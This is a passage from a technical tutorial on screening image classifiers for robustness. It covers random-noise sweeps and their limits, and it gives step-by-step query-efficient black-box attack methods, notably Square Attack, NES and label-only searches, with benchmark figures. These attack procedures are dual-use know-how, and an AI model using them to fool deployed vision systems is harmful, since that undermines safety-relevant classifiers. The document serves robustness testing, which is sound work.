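At σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is 0.23 away, since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01)$ is −2.33. In an image of 3,072 values, though, a typical noisy version lies 5.54 from the original, more than twenty times as far. Nearly all of that distance is parallel to the boundary, which brings the image no closer to an error. An adversary puts the entire perturbation in the direction of the nearest error, so a length of 0.23 is enough to reach it.

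This contrast comes from the number of dimensions. In an image with only three values, a typical draw at σ = 0.1 would lie 0.17 from the original, closer than the error is.

Suppose one image in the invented screen produces 12 errors in 300 draws at σ = 0.1. The error rate is 4%, with a Clopper–Pearson interval of about 2% to 7%, and the formula gives a distance of 0.15 to 0.20 to the nearest error. This image is a promising target because that distance is well within the search limit of 0.5. The tester can also check the assumption that the boundary is flat, since a flat boundary implies the same distance at every noise strength. At σ = 0.25, this image should produce roughly 60 to 90 errors in 300 draws. If the model makes 5 or 200, the boundary is not flat on that scale and the distance estimate deserves little trust.

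A model with ten classes has several boundaries around each image, and noise can carry the image across any of them. Errors from boundaries farther away raise μ, so the formula underestimates the distance.

**How many clean draws rule out a nearby error.** The formula can also be used in reverse, to conclude from a clean record that no error lies within 0.5, but only if there are enough draws. The table gives the number needed for one image at 95% confidence, assuming a flat boundary and ignoring clipping. The last column gives the distance within which the planned 300 draws, if all are clean, would rule out an error.

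| σ | Error rate if the boundary is 0.5 away | Clean draws needed to rule that out | Distance supported by 300 clean draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 8 × 10⁻²⁴ | about 4 × 10²³ | 0.12 |
| 0.1 | 2.9 × 10⁻⁷ | about 10 million | 0.23 |
| 0.25 | 2.3% | 131 | 0.58 |

The enormous differences arise because σ is the yardstick for the distance. At σ = 0.1, a boundary 0.5 away is five standard deviations off, and a normal random number gets that far about three times in ten million. At σ = 0.25, the same boundary is only two standard deviations away and would cause an error roughly once in 44 draws. If 131 draws then produce none, the boundary is probably farther off. (To claim this for all 200 images at once, the tester would need 361 draws each, more than the plan allows.)

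Strong noise is less useful than it first appears, because real classifiers seldom get through it without errors. Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of σ = 0.25 and tested it with noise of the same strength. Even under these favourable conditions, it labelled only 62.2% of the test images correctly. At σ = 0.1, a network trained on noise of that strength still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand on each of roughly 40% of the test images. Strong noise also moves the image much farther, and a boundary that is flat over a distance of 0.2 can easily bend over a distance of 14.

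Weak noise, by contrast, can miss a nearby boundary. A tester might want noise whose typical norm equals the search limit of 0.5, so that errors count as failures. That requires σ = 0.009, which puts a boundary 0.3 away at 33 standard deviations, too far for any practical number of draws to reach.

### Two ways the estimate can fail

Nothing guarantees a flat boundary, and it is easy to construct error regions for which the formula is badly wrong in either direction.

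A model could err only inside a small ball of radius 0.1, centred 0.3 from the clean image. Every point in the ball is within the limit of 0.5, so the image is not robust. Noise with σ = 0.1 would have to land within 0.4 of the clean image to hit the ball, but in 3,072 dimensions nearly all draws land about 5.54 away. The probability of a hit is below 10⁻²⁸⁰⁰, so the noise sweep would find no errors in any feasible number of draws.

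A model could be correct everywhere inside a sphere of radius 5.54 around the clean image and wrong everywhere outside it. About half of all draws at σ = 0.1 fall just outside the sphere, so the error rate is 50% and the formula puts the nearest error at distance zero. The nearest error is actually at distance 5.54, more than ten times the perturbation limit.

The two cases differ in the shape of the region where the model is right. If that region is convex (a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it), the formula can underestimate the distance, as it does for the sphere, but not overestimate it. A small pocket of errors makes the region non-convex, so the formula can overestimate the distance. The pocket is the more dangerous case for a screen because the tester would wrongly conclude that the image is safe.

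A theorem in the same paper looks like a way out, because it makes no assumption about the boundary at all. This is the *Gaussian isoperimetric inequality*. Take any error region, however strange, that contains a fraction μ of the noisy versions of an image, with μ below one half. For every distance $r$, the share of noisy images that lie within $r$ of an error is at least

$$\Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+r/\sigma\big).$$

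This expression equals $\Phi(0)=1/2$ when $r=-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$. So at least half of the noisy images have an error within that distance, and the median distance to an error is largest when the error region is a half-space.

The theorem uses the same expression as the half-space formula, but it measures distance from the *noisy* images. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, it guarantees that at least half of the noisy images are within 0.23 of an error. It gives no such guarantee for the clean image, which is 5.54 away from them. If the sphere in the example had a radius of 5.71, noise would cross it about 1% of the time. A typical noisy image would then be only 0.17 from an error, as the theorem requires, but the clean image would have no error within 5.7. Any claim about the clean image's distance from an error therefore depends on how real models behave.

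### How well real models fit

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula on several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet classifiers, including some trained with Gaussian noise and one adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model. For each test image, they found the σ at which 1% of noisy versions were misclassified. They then used PGD to search for the nearest misclassification within an ℓ2 distance of 1 and compared its distance with the formula's prediction. For most images, the two distances were close. The adversarially trained model deviated most from the formula, and its errors were farther away than predicted from its noise results.

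That is good evidence that flat boundaries are a sensible first guess for ordinary image classifiers. However, the error PGD finds may not be the nearest one, so the true distances may be shorter than measured. The plots also show medians for groups of 50 images, which can hide individual images that fit poorly.

Results from a single image can mislead. In one of their illustrations, noise with σ = 0.08 made an ImageNet model label a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. From that rate, the formula predicts a poodle error at distance 0.246. A targeted attack found one at 0.189, a decent match given that the noisy images lay about 31 away. But an untargeted attack on the same image found a different wrong label, "indri", at only 0.024. A tester who cares about any error has to count every wrong label in the noise, and even then should treat the predicted distance as a hint about where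 to search.

They also compared the models with the isoperimetric bound. They sampled 1,000 noisy versions of each test image, ran 200 steps of PGD from each version, and took the median distance to an error. For all five models, the distances were close to the maximum possible under the bound at the measured error rates. When a model is already near this maximum, the distance from its noisy images to errors can't increase much unless its error rate in noise also falls. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training increased the distance and lowered the error rate in noise.

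The clearest exception was an adversarially trained model for MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of handwritten digits. The model withstood small ℓ∞ perturbations, apparently by learning to turn every pixel black or white first. This is unusually easy on MNIST because nearly all the pixels are already close to black or white. With Gaussian noise at σ = 0.3, however, the model's accuracy was 78.2%, against 96.9% for an ordinarily trained model. With pepper noise, the figures were 27.5% and 81.4%. Ranking the two models by a noise sweep would have put the adversarially trained one second, even though it better resists small ℓ∞ attacks.

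Noise was much better at exposing bad defences. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken, including JPEG compression, reduced colour depth, and random resizing and padding, and found that none improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. These defences had mostly made gradient-based attacks fail without removing the nearby errors, a problem known as gradient masking. A noise sweep would have given their inventors an early warning with very little computation.

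If a defence is claimed to greatly improve robustness to worst-case perturbations but shows no improvement under noise, the claim deserves suspicion and should be tested with a stronger search. Such a claim can still be true, as it is for the digit classifier, so improvement under noise should not be treated as a pass mark.

### Recent comparisons of random and worst-case robustness

Better accuracy under noise is very weak evidence of worst-case robustness. Zhang and colleagues' results for ResNet-18 models trained on CIFAR-10 in different ways show this. The noise columns cover images that the model labels correctly without noise, while the AutoAttack column covers all test images.

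| Training | Accuracy without noise | Correct under noise up to ±0.03 | Correct under noise up to ±0.12 | Correct under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 47.07% | 0.0% |
| With uniform noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 70.48% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial (PGD) | 83.83% | 99.63% | 94.85% | 46.34% |

At ±0.03, the noise-trained and adversarially trained models are only half a percentage point apart, even though AutoAttack broke every image on the first and failed on nearly half on the second. At ±0.12 the gap grows to 24 points, which is a reason to include strong noise even when nobody expects it in use. But strong noise still doesn't reveal that the noise-trained model has no worst-case robustness, because that model does much better under it than the ordinary one.

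The half-space picture explains the gap. Uniform noise of up to ±0.03 moves an image toward a flat boundary by a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.017. A deliberate perturbation with the same ℓ∞ limit can shift each of the 3,072 values in the direction that brings the image closer to the boundary, moving it by as much as 1.66, or 96 standard deviations.

Zhang and colleagues found across their benchmark that adversarial training usually improved noise robustness too, often by more than training on noise did. Training on noise barely helped against strong attacks. In a screen, poor noise results are therefore much more informative about a model than good ones. The adversarially trained models were less accurate on clean images. Counting all images, the PGD-trained model in the table gets about 84% right under the weak noise and the ordinary model about 93%, so the ordinary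 model could well be the better choice for a camera whose only problem is noise.

Rossolini compared noise and attacks at equal size, drawing up to 700,000 random perturbations for each image and counting the image as misclassified if any draw caused an error. On both ImageNet and CIFAR-10, attacks fooled a standard network on far more images, and random search matched them only when the perturbations were large. This is consistent with the results of Ford and colleagues, who used noise to predict the distance of attacks, because their noise was more than twenty times as long as the perturbations it predicted. At equal length, the half-space model also implies that noise almost never finds the error.

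He then asked whether an attack at least points toward a region where noise often causes errors. Let $v$ be the unit vector in the direction of a successful attack. He drew random vectors from a Gaussian centred on $\kappa v$ instead of zero, and rescaled each to the size of the attack. With $\kappa=0$ this is ordinary random noise, and as $\kappa$ grows the draws concentrate around the attack. For ImageNet he recommends $\kappa\approx19$, which is small compared with the random part's typical length of about 390.

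With an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, 20 steps of PGD fooled a VGG-16 network on 99.9% of images, but only 3.6% of the mildly steered draws around those perturbations caused errors. FGSM, a single-step attack that most researchers regard as weak, fooled the network on 96.2% of images, and 18.6% of the steered draws around its perturbations caused errors. Stronger attacks tend to find narrower regions of error, so a tester asked about sensor noise can't substitute an attack's success rate for a noise sweep.

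He also found that images vulnerable to draws close to pure noise were mostly ones on which the model was already unsure, while confident predictions held up. This is useful when draws are scarce, because a tester with score access can see in advance which images are likely to produce errors in the sweep. High confidence is not evidence that a prediction will also withstand an attack.

### Fog, contrast and other corruptions

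Camera images can also have blur, fog or poor contrast, and robustness to Gaussian noise doesn't reliably extend to these. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark by Hendrycks and Dietterich that applies 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. On the CIFAR-10 version, adversarial training raised average accuracy from 76.3% to 80.9%. It helped a great deal with some types of blur, raising accuracy on images distorted as if by frosted glass from 51.1% to 80.2%.

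Adversarial training and training on Gaussian noise both reduced accuracy under severe fog and contrast changes. At the most severe contrast level, the ordinary model was 85.7% accurate, the adversarially trained model 55.3%, and the model trained on Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 only 19.4%, even though the noise-trained model had the highest average of all, 81.2%. Under severe fog, the ordinary model was 76.6% accurate, the adversarially trained model 44.2%, and the noise-trained model 38.0%. Someone who used the averages to choose a model for outdoor use would have picked the worst of the three in fog. A screen should report each corruption separately and list the ones that matter in deployment first.

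The zero-failure bound works for these changes just as it does for noise, provided the tester can sample them at random, for instance by drawing a brightness change between −40% and +40%. It then bounds the error rate over that range of brightness, with that distribution. Pautov, Tursynbek and colleagues (2021), in *CC-Cert*, try to get more out of each draw by using the class probabilities. Let $g$ be half the gap between the two highest probabilities on the clean image. If no class probability changes by as much as $g$, the decision can't change. So the error rate is at most the chance that the largest change, $Z$, reaches $g$, and for any positive number $t$

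$$P(Z\ge g)\le \frac{E[e^{tZ}]}{e^{tg}}.$$

Pautov and colleagues estimate the expectation from 200 random rotations, shifts or brightness changes and choose the $t$ that gives the smallest bound. They repeat this 30 times and keep the largest result, with a small correction, which takes 6,000 queries per image. With 6,000 clean draws, simple counting would give a bound of 0.05% without any assumption about $Z$. Their method can give a smaller bound when all the observed changes are small, but it relies on assumptions about the distribution of $e^{tZ}$, and a sample of 200 tends to miss rare large changes, so counting is safer for a quick screen.

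How the tester stores the images can change the results more than the choice of model does. The public ImageNet version of the corruption benchmark consists of JPEG files, so every image was compressed after it was corrupted. Ford and colleagues tested a noise-trained model on the most severe Gaussian noise. Its accuracy was 57% when they added the noise in memory, but 10% on the public files, which had the same type and strength of noise. People can hardly see the difference between the two sets of images.

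Compression also distorted comparisons between models. Averaged over the five strengths of Gaussian noise, training on noise raised accuracy from 40.3% to 67.5% on images held in memory, but only from 36.6% to 40.3% on the compressed files. On moderate fog, the ordinary model led by almost six points in memory but trailed by a tenth of a point after compression.

The tester should therefore add noise in memory or save the images in a lossless format, and record which method was used. As a simple check, the tester can send a few dozen noisy images both ways and compare the labels. If the deployed service accepts only JPEG files, the test should include compression, but the results then describe the combined effect of noise and compression, and the half-space formula no longer applies to them directly.

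## Searching for a misclassification with few queries

In a noise sweep, the model's answers have no influence on the next draw. A search uses each answer to choose the next perturbation, so it can reach errors that random noise would almost never hit. With score access, the useful part of the answer is the margin, which the noise sweep also records:

$$L(x')=f_y(x')-\max_{k\ne y}f_k(x').$$

The model labels $x'$ correctly while the margin is positive and wrongly once it drops below zero, so the tester tries to lower the margin without exceeding the perturbation limit. Some methods estimate the slope of the margin from differences between scores. Others try random changes and keep those that lower the margin. With label-only access, the tester learns only the sign of the margin and has to follow the decision boundary by checking which side each query falls on.

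### Estimating a gradient from scores

A pair of queries gives the slope along one direction. The most direct way to estimate a whole gradient, called *finite differences*, is to use a separate pair for each input number, because nudging one number doesn't measure the slope along another. One gradient for the invented classifier therefore takes 6,144 queries, six times the cap per image, and the search needs a new gradient after every step. Ilyas and colleagues, in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, give the count for an ImageNet classifier that takes 299×299 colour images: 2 × 299 × 299 × 3 = 536,406. Nudging each number in one direction only, and comparing with a single query of the unperturbed image, would roughly halve the number of queries, but that is still far too many.

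Their alternative is to nudge all the numbers at once in random directions, a technique known as *natural evolution strategies* (NES). The tester draws $m$ Gaussian vectors $u_i$ and queries the model on both sides of the image along each. Applied to the margin, the estimate is

$$\hat g=\frac{1}{2m\sigma}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\big[L(x+\sigma u_i)-L(x-\sigma u_i)\big]\,u_i.$$

The estimate $\hat g$ weights each direction by how steeply the margin rises along it, with a negative weight if the margin falls. The search then takes an ordinary PGD step, using $\hat g$ in place of the true gradient.

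With 25 pairs of queries per step, the estimate is crude. In 3,072 dimensions, its cosine with the true gradient is about $\sqrt{25/3072}$, or 0.09, compared with 1 for perfect alignment and typically 0.02 for a single random direction. The method still works because the errors in successive estimates point in different directions and partly cancel, while the components along the true gradient add up. But a cap of 1,000 queries allows only 20 steps. Ilyas and colleagues tested NES on 1,000 ImageNet images with an ℓ∞ limit of 0.05, and it succeeded on 99.2% of them with a median of 11,550 queries. Those attacks were targeted, unlike the search in the invented screen.

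### Square Attack step by step

Random search needs no slope at all. It changes the image, queries the model, and keeps the change if the margin fell. The best-known version for images comes from Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*. With an ℓ∞ limit of ε, it works as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide. Each stripe shifts each colour channel by either +ε or −ε, at random. Query the result.
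2. Pick a square at a random position. For each colour channel, add either +2ε or −2ε to every pixel in the square.
3. Project the result back into the allowed region, by clipping each total change to between −ε and +ε and each pixel value to between 0 and 1.
4. Query the model. Keep the new image if its margin is lower than the best so far, and otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat from step 2 with gradually smaller squares, until the margin falls below zero or the queries run out.

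Step 2 uses 2ε, twice the limit, so that it can flip a pixel from one end of its allowed range to the other. A pixel at +ε that receives −2ε ends at −ε. One already at −ε would go to −3ε, but the projection returns it to −ε. Apart from pixels close to black or white, every number in the image therefore stays at one end of its allowed range, so the search uses the full limit.

Each square initially covers 5% of the image. With a limit of 10,000 iterations, this area halves at iterations 10, 50, 200, 1,000, 2,000, 4,000, 6,000 and 8,000, so on a 224×224 image the side shrinks from 50 pixels to 3. The large early squares set a rough pattern, which the smaller ones refine. A tester with a lower limit shortens the schedule in proportion.

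This invented run uses a 4×4 greyscale image with every pixel at 0.50 and an ℓ∞ limit of 0.10. The margin equals 0.50, plus the total change in the left half, minus the total change in the right half. The tester sees only the margins in the table, not this formula. All squares are 2×2.

| Query | Change tried | Margin | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stripes: columns at +0.1, −0.1, −0.1, +0.1 | 0.50 | Starting point |
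| 2 | Rows 1–2, columns 1–2, lowered | 0.10 | Accepted |
| 3 | Rows 3–4, columns 3–4, lowered | 0.50 | Rejected |
| 4 | Rows 1–2, columns 2–3, raised | 0.10 | Rejected |
| 5 | Rows 2–3, columns 3–4, raised | −0.30 | Misclassified, stop |

The stripes happen to cancel out, so the first query leaves the margin unchanged. In query 2, the two pixels in column 1 flip from +0.1 to −0.1, while those in column 2 are already at −0.1 and stay there. The left half's total drops by 0.4, and so does the margin. Query 3 raises the margin, so the search restores the previous image. Query 4 lowers the margin in column 3 but raises it equally in column 2. The search rejects this change too, because it keeps only changes that lower the margin. Query 5 flips two pixels in column 3 and takes the margin below zero. Every pixel is now at 0.40 or 0.60, exactly at the limit.

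The invented screen needs the ℓ2 version, which can't push every pixel to its own limit because one limit covers the whole perturbation. It starts with a 5×5 grid of tiles scaled to norm ε. For each update, it picks two square windows, sets the perturbation in one to zero, and uses the freed norm to add a pattern with two peaks of opposite sign in the other. On 32×32 images with a cap of 1,000 queries, the windows would start about 7 pixels wide and shrink to the minimum of 3 by query 100.

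### The ImageNet results

Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the ℓ∞ version on three models without defences, using 1,000 ImageNet images, ε = 0.05 and a cap of 10,000 queries per image. SignHunter, which estimates only the signs of the gradient, had the closest mean query count.

| Model | Square Attack: failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries | SignHunter: failure rate | Mean queries | Median queries |
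|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | 0.3% | 197 | 24 | 1.0% | 471 | 95 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.0% | 73 | 11 | 0.1% | 129 | 39 |
| VGG-16 | 0.0% | 31 | 1 | 0.3% | 95 | 43 |

Here "failure" means the attack failed, and the query figures cover only the images on which it succeeded. The median of 1 on VGG-16 means the opening stripes alone fooled the model on at least half of those images. The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of images took hundreds or thousands of queries.

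These numbers are out of date. The limit was generous and nobody had trained the models to resist attack, so a median of 11 is unlikely on a hardened model.

The ℓ2 results are a better guide for the invented screen. With a limit of 5, Square Attack failed on 7.1%, 0.7% and 0.8% of images, and it averaged 616 queries on ResNet-50 instead of 73. Another attack, SimBA, averaged fewer queries on that model, 582, but failed on 12.7% of the images. On the images where all three tested attacks succeeded, Square Attack averaged 287 queries and SimBA 563.

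**Why squares.** An ablation shows that the random search does not succeed mainly by luck. The researchers changed one design choice at a time and ran every variant on ResNet-50 with the same limit and the same rule for accepting changes. Every variant eventually made the model misclassify all the images.

| Pixels changed in each update | Signs | Start | Mean queries | Median queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
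| Scattered at random | Independent | Stripes | 401 | 48 |
| Scattered at random | One per colour | Stripes | 339 | 53 |
| Square | Independent | Stripes | 153 | 15 |
| Rectangle | One per colour | Stripes | 93 | 16 |
| Square | One per colour | Random | 91 | 26 |
| Square | One per colour | Stripes | 73 | 11 |

The first and last rows differ only in the *proposal distribution*, the rule for drawing random changes. The better rule cuts the mean number of queries from 401 to 73.

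Andriushchenko and colleagues attribute the advantage of squares to how convolutional networks process images. The first layer slides small filters across the picture, and a filter reacts most when the change covers its whole window. Among shapes with an area of 36 pixels, a 6×6 square fully covers a 3×3 filter in 16 positions, a 4×9 rectangle in 14, and a 2×18 strip in none. Scattered pixels hardly ever cover one. The shared sign helps because neighbouring pixels often affect the margin in the same direction. In the ideal case, the effects of all 64 pixels in an 8×8 square add up to 64 times the effect of one pixel. With independent signs, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about 8 times the effect of one pixel.

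This reasoning is specific to images, and partly to convolutional networks. A tester who uses the accept-or-reject loop on audio or tabular data can't expect the same efficiency without a proposal that suits the data. On images, the default settings seem safe. Starting squares from 1.25% to 40% of the image all kept the mean number of queries on ResNet-50 below 140, so the tester doesn't need to use queries on tuning.

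### Searching with labels only

The accept-or-reject rule doesn't work when the model returns only labels, because nearly every small change to a correctly classified image leaves the label the same, whether or not the change helped. Label-only methods instead start with an image that the model already gets wrong, usually one far outside the limit, and move it toward the original while keeping the label wrong. The starting image can be a photograph of another class or a noisy version that the model misclassified in the noise sweep, which takes no new queries.

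The basic tool is binary search. The tester queries the midpoint between the misclassified image and the original, keeps the half in which the label changes, and repeats. If the two images are 12.8 apart, ten queries locate the boundary on the line between them to within 0.0125. But the nearest error probably lies in another direction.

*Boundary Attack*, one of the earliest label-only methods, searches for that direction by a random walk. From a point on the boundary, it takes a random sideways step, then a small step toward the original, and keeps the result if the label is still wrong. Xu, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the Convergence Rate of Ray Search Optimization for Query-Efficient Hard-Label Attacks*, call this approach highly inefficient because it ignores most of the information from past queries.

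*HopSkipJump* uses more of that information by estimating which way the boundary faces. It tries $B$ small random steps $u_i$ from a boundary point and records $\phi_i=+1$ if the label is wrong and $-1$ if it is correct. The average

$$\hat w=\frac1B\sum_{i=1}^{B}\phi_i u_i$$

points roughly into the region of errors. The attack moves a step along $\hat w$, runs a binary search back toward the original, and starts again from the new boundary point, which is usually closer. *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (2026) notes that methods of this kind typically need large query budgets, because a single ±1 says so little about the boundary's orientation.

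A *ray search* looks for the direction in which the boundary is closest. Measuring the distance along one direction takes a full binary search, but a method called Sign-OPT avoids most of these searches. To learn whether a slightly turned direction is better, it queries one point in the new direction at the old distance. If the model mislabels that point, the boundary is closer in the new direction.

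All of this takes many queries. In the same test where NES needed a median of 11,550 queries, Ilyas and colleagues also tried a label-only attack on 100 images. It succeeded on 90% of them, with a median of 2.7 million queries. They replaced each missing score with the results for 50 noisy copies of the image, so a gradient estimate that had taken 50 queries now took 2,500.

Newer methods do far better. Xu and colleagues compared their own attacks with 13 others on 1,000 ImageNet images. The table shows the average ℓ2 distance between the original image and the misclassified one after 2,000 and 10,000 queries, for some of the untargeted attacks. The last two rows show their own attacks.

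| Search | Inception-v4: 2,000 | 10,000 | Swin Transformer: 2,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HopSkipJump | 44.5 | 11.7 | 45.9 | 10.6 |
| Sign-OPT | 48.2 | 8.8 | 53.4 | 9.9 |
| GeoDA | 20.1 | 9.7 | 36.9 | 19.1 |
| QEBA | 16.5 | 3.7 | 31.1 | 7.0 |
| ARS-OPT-S | 25.0 | 3.9 | 23.0 | 4.0 |
| PARS-OPT, two substitutes | 9.9 | 3.1 | 12.7 | 3.2 |

The ranking of the attacks depends on both the model and the budget. After 2,000 queries on Inception-v4, GeoDA, which assumes that the boundary is nearly flat, had found a misclassified image less than half as far from the original as HopSkipJump's. On the Swin Transformer, GeoDA's image ended up almost twice as far away as HopSkipJump's. QEBA and ARS-OPT-S save queries by drawing their random directions from a smaller space, which for ARS-OPT-S has 9,408 dimensions instead of more than 150,000. The comparison doesn't look rigged in favor of ARS-OPT-S,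 the researchers' own method, because QEBA finishes slightly ahead of it on Inception-v4.

The starting image also matters. In *Boosting Ray Search Procedure of Hard-label Attacks with Transfer-based Priors* (2025), a version of Sign-OPT with one substitute model reached an average distance of 42.4 after 2,000 queries, compared with 15.3 when it started from a PGD perturbation. After 10,000 queries the gap had nearly closed, with distances of 5.8 and 4.9 respectively.

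These results are discouraging for a test capped at 1,000 queries. If the change is spread evenly, the invented screen's limit of 0.5 over 3,072 numbers corresponds to about 4.7 over the 268,203 numbers in an Inception-v4 input. HopSkipJump's average change after 2,000 queries was more than nine times that limit. The comparison is loose, since small images give the search fewer directions to explore and a few images that are hard to attack can inflate an average. Xu and colleagues also attacked CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, and allowed a change more than three times as large per number as the screen does. After 10,000 queries, Sign-OPT had succeeded on 19.4% of images, ARS-OPT on 30.7%, and their attack with two substitute models on 78.8%.

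Unlike a score-based search, a label-only search gives, for every image, the distance to the nearest misclassified version it found. Among the images that survive, one with a misclassified version at distance 0.6 is a much better candidate for a longer search than one whose nearest is at distance 6.

### Choosing a small set of searches

The broadest independent comparison is still BlackboxBench, in which Zheng and colleagues ran 16 score-based and 13 label-only attacks published up to 2023. Among methods that need no substitute model, Square Attack was the best random search using scores, SignHunter was the best gradient estimator, and RayS was the best random search using labels. Among methods that use a substitute model, MCG performed best with scores and CISA performed best with labels.

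An attack has to suit the threat model, so a tester can't simply run the ones that ranked best. RayS was built for untargeted ℓ∞ attacks. Andriushchenko and colleagues point out that the ℓ2 version of SignHunter tries only perturbations that change every input value by the same amount, so it can't concentrate the change on a few important pixels. An attack's ranking under one norm is also weak evidence of its ranking under another. Sign-OPT did poorly in the ℓ∞ budget comparison by Zheng and colleagues, but in the ℓ2 results above it ended closer to the original than HopSkipJump did on both models.

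Success rates also depend on the perturbation limit. In BlackboxBench's ℓ∞ tests at 32/255, every score-based attack except NES succeeded on all the images, and NES succeeded on 79%. At 1/255, no attack succeeded on more than 31%, a rate that Square Attack reached without a substitute model. Attacks on two newer architectures, ConvNeXt-T and ViT-B/16, generally took more queries per success than attacks on ResNet-50 and VGG-19, so a query budget based on the old ResNet-50 figures may be too small for a current model.

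The newest results on score-based attacks don't clearly change which attack to choose for a query-limited screen. *GreedyPixel* (2025) describes an attack that tries all eight combinations of +ε and −ε on a pixel's three colour channels. It reports that the attack succeeds more often than MCG but uses more queries. The eight queries can run in parallel, which saves time but doesn't reduce the number of queries.

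When the query budget allows a second search, that search should fail for different reasons from the first. Suppose Square Attack breaks 35 of 100 images on a practice model (all numbers here are invented). A gradient estimator breaks 30, but Square Attack had already broken 28 of those, so the two together break 37. A label-only search breaks only 12, but Square Attack missed 6 of those, so that pair breaks 41. The label-only search is therefore the better one to add, even though it is the weakest on its own. The tester should then check that splitting the same total number of queries between the two searches still breaks more images than giving them all to Square Attack.

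A weak label-only search might find misclassifications that a score-based search misses. Zheng and colleagues tested a defence called AAA, which alters the reported scores to steer score-based attacks in the wrong direction, and it sharply cut those attacks' success rates. A label-only search doesn't use the scores, so altering them can't mislead it. Similarly, random search can succeed where gradient estimation fails, since Square Attack still works on some models whose gradients are misleading. Label-only methods also differ from one another. In targeted tests on defended ImageNet models, RayS kept a success rate above 70%, while Sign-OPT and its predecessor often failed on every image.

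For the invented screen, the best choice is probably a single run of the ℓ2 Square Attack with all 1,000 queries. Splitting the queries among three attacks would leave gradient estimation with six steps, and a label-only search would make very little progress beyond its starting image. With 10,000 queries per image, it would make sense to run Square Attack first, then gradient estimation on the images it fails to get misclassified, then a label-only search on any that remain. If the model's scores look odd, for example because they jump between a few fixed values, the label-only search should come earlier.

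### Verifying each failure

A search reports a hit when its code calculates that an image has a negative margin and is within the limit. Either calculation can be wrong, so the tester should check every hit separately before adding it to the list of failures. The best way is to save the perturbed image in a lossless format, load it again, and run the checks on the loaded copy.

To check the perturbation's size, the tester subtracts the original from the loaded image and computes the norm again. The ℓ2 Square Attack keeps its perturbations at almost exactly the limit, so any rounding afterwards tends to push them over. The typical rounding error, with a norm of 0.06, turns a perturbation of 0.4996 into one of about 0.5035, which is over the limit and so doesn't count as a failure under the claim. Running the search with a working limit of 0.49 avoids most of these cases. Attacks with no fixed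 limit also need this check. SimBA, for example, is designed to keep its perturbations small but doesn't cap them, so Andriushchenko and colleagues counted its results as successes only when the norm was below the threshold.

Every pixel value must be one of the 256 levels from 0 to 1. Saving and reloading the image enforces this but may also change the image, so the size check and the final query should use the loaded copy.

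A person should compare the original and perturbed images side by side to check their true label. At an ℓ2 norm of 0.5, the perturbation will rarely change what the picture shows. More often, the label in the data set is wrong. If a photograph of a deer is labelled "horse" and the model also predicts "horse", the search may report a misclassification when the perturbation has only changed the prediction to the correct "deer". The tester should decide how to handle ambiguous images without knowing how the decision will affect the result.

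To check that a misclassification is repeatable, the tester sends the perturbed image again in a fresh call, outside the search code, and sends the original too, which the model must still label correctly. A search that stops at the first negative margin leaves many hits only just across the boundary, where a small numerical difference between two machines or batch sizes can flip the label back. Recording the margin along with the label helps, because a hit with a margin of −0.0001 is more likely to flip back than one at −0.3.

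The fresh call also catches preprocessing mistakes. The public code for the Bandits attack selected the correctly classified images without standardising them, although the network had been trained on standardised images, so it ran the attack on the wrong set. After Andriushchenko and colleagues fixed the bug, the attack's ℓ∞ failure rate on VGG-16 was 2.0%, compared with 8.4% in the original paper. In a screen, such a mistake could easily make a model look more robust than it is.

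If a hit doesn't pass the check, the search on that image stopped too early. The tester should resume it with the remaining queries, since otherwise the image would count as a survivor without a full search. Suppose the search on the invented classifier reports 82 hits among the 200 images. Checking them takes 164 queries, two per hit. Two perturbations exceed 0.5 after saving, and the resumed searches on those images reach the query cap without finding another misclassification. The list then holds 80 verified failures, and 120 images survive.

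## What a failed search does and does not show

Suppose the developers of the invented classifier retrain it after seeing the 80 failures. The tester repeats the search on a fresh random sample of 200 images that the new version labels correctly. The search finds verified failures for 58 images within 1,000 queries, and the other 142 survive. The surviving fraction has risen from 60% to 71%.

The 58 failures are established, but the 142 survivors are harder to interpret. The search on each survivor stopped when the queries ran out, and nobody knows whether another thousand queries would have produced a failure.

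### The survival curve

For each image $i$, the tester records $T_i$, the query at which the search first found a verified misclassification. For a survivor, the tester knows only that $T_i$ is above 1,000. Statisticians call this a *censored* observation. Medical trials have the same problem when they end while some patients are still alive. Leaving those patients out would make the average survival time look far too short.

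The *survival curve* keeps the unfinished images in the count. At every number of queries $q$, it gives the share of images still unbroken:

$$\hat S(q)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\mathbf 1[T_i>q].$$

This is the sample estimate of $S(q)$, and it can only fall as $q$ grows. The retrained classifier's curve, with invented numbers, looks like this:

| Queries | Images broken so far | Surviving fraction | Share of the remaining images broken since the previous row |
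|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 99% | – |
| 60 | 18 | 91% | 8.1% |
| 125 | 30 | 85% | 6.6% |
| 250 | 41 | 79.5% | 6.5% |
| 500 | 50 | 75% | 5.7% |
| 1,000 | 58 | 71% | 5.3% |

Each doubling of the queries still breaks 5% or 6% of the remaining images, although this curve seems to level off on an ordinary axis because the first 500 queries broke 50 images and the next 500 only eight. If the next doubling broke 5% of the remaining images, about seven more would fail. That is a reasonable guess for planning a longer search, but it isn't a measurement.

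The curve also depends on the query cap, because Square Attack scales its schedule for shrinking squares to the cap. After 1,000 queries, a run capped at 10,000 has halved the squares' area four times, while a run capped at 1,000 has halved it eight times. The first 1,000 queries of the longer run are therefore not the same search as a complete run capped at 1,000.

If some images got fewer queries than others, for instance because the interface went down, the simple fraction no longer works. The usual replacement is the Kaplan–Meier estimate,

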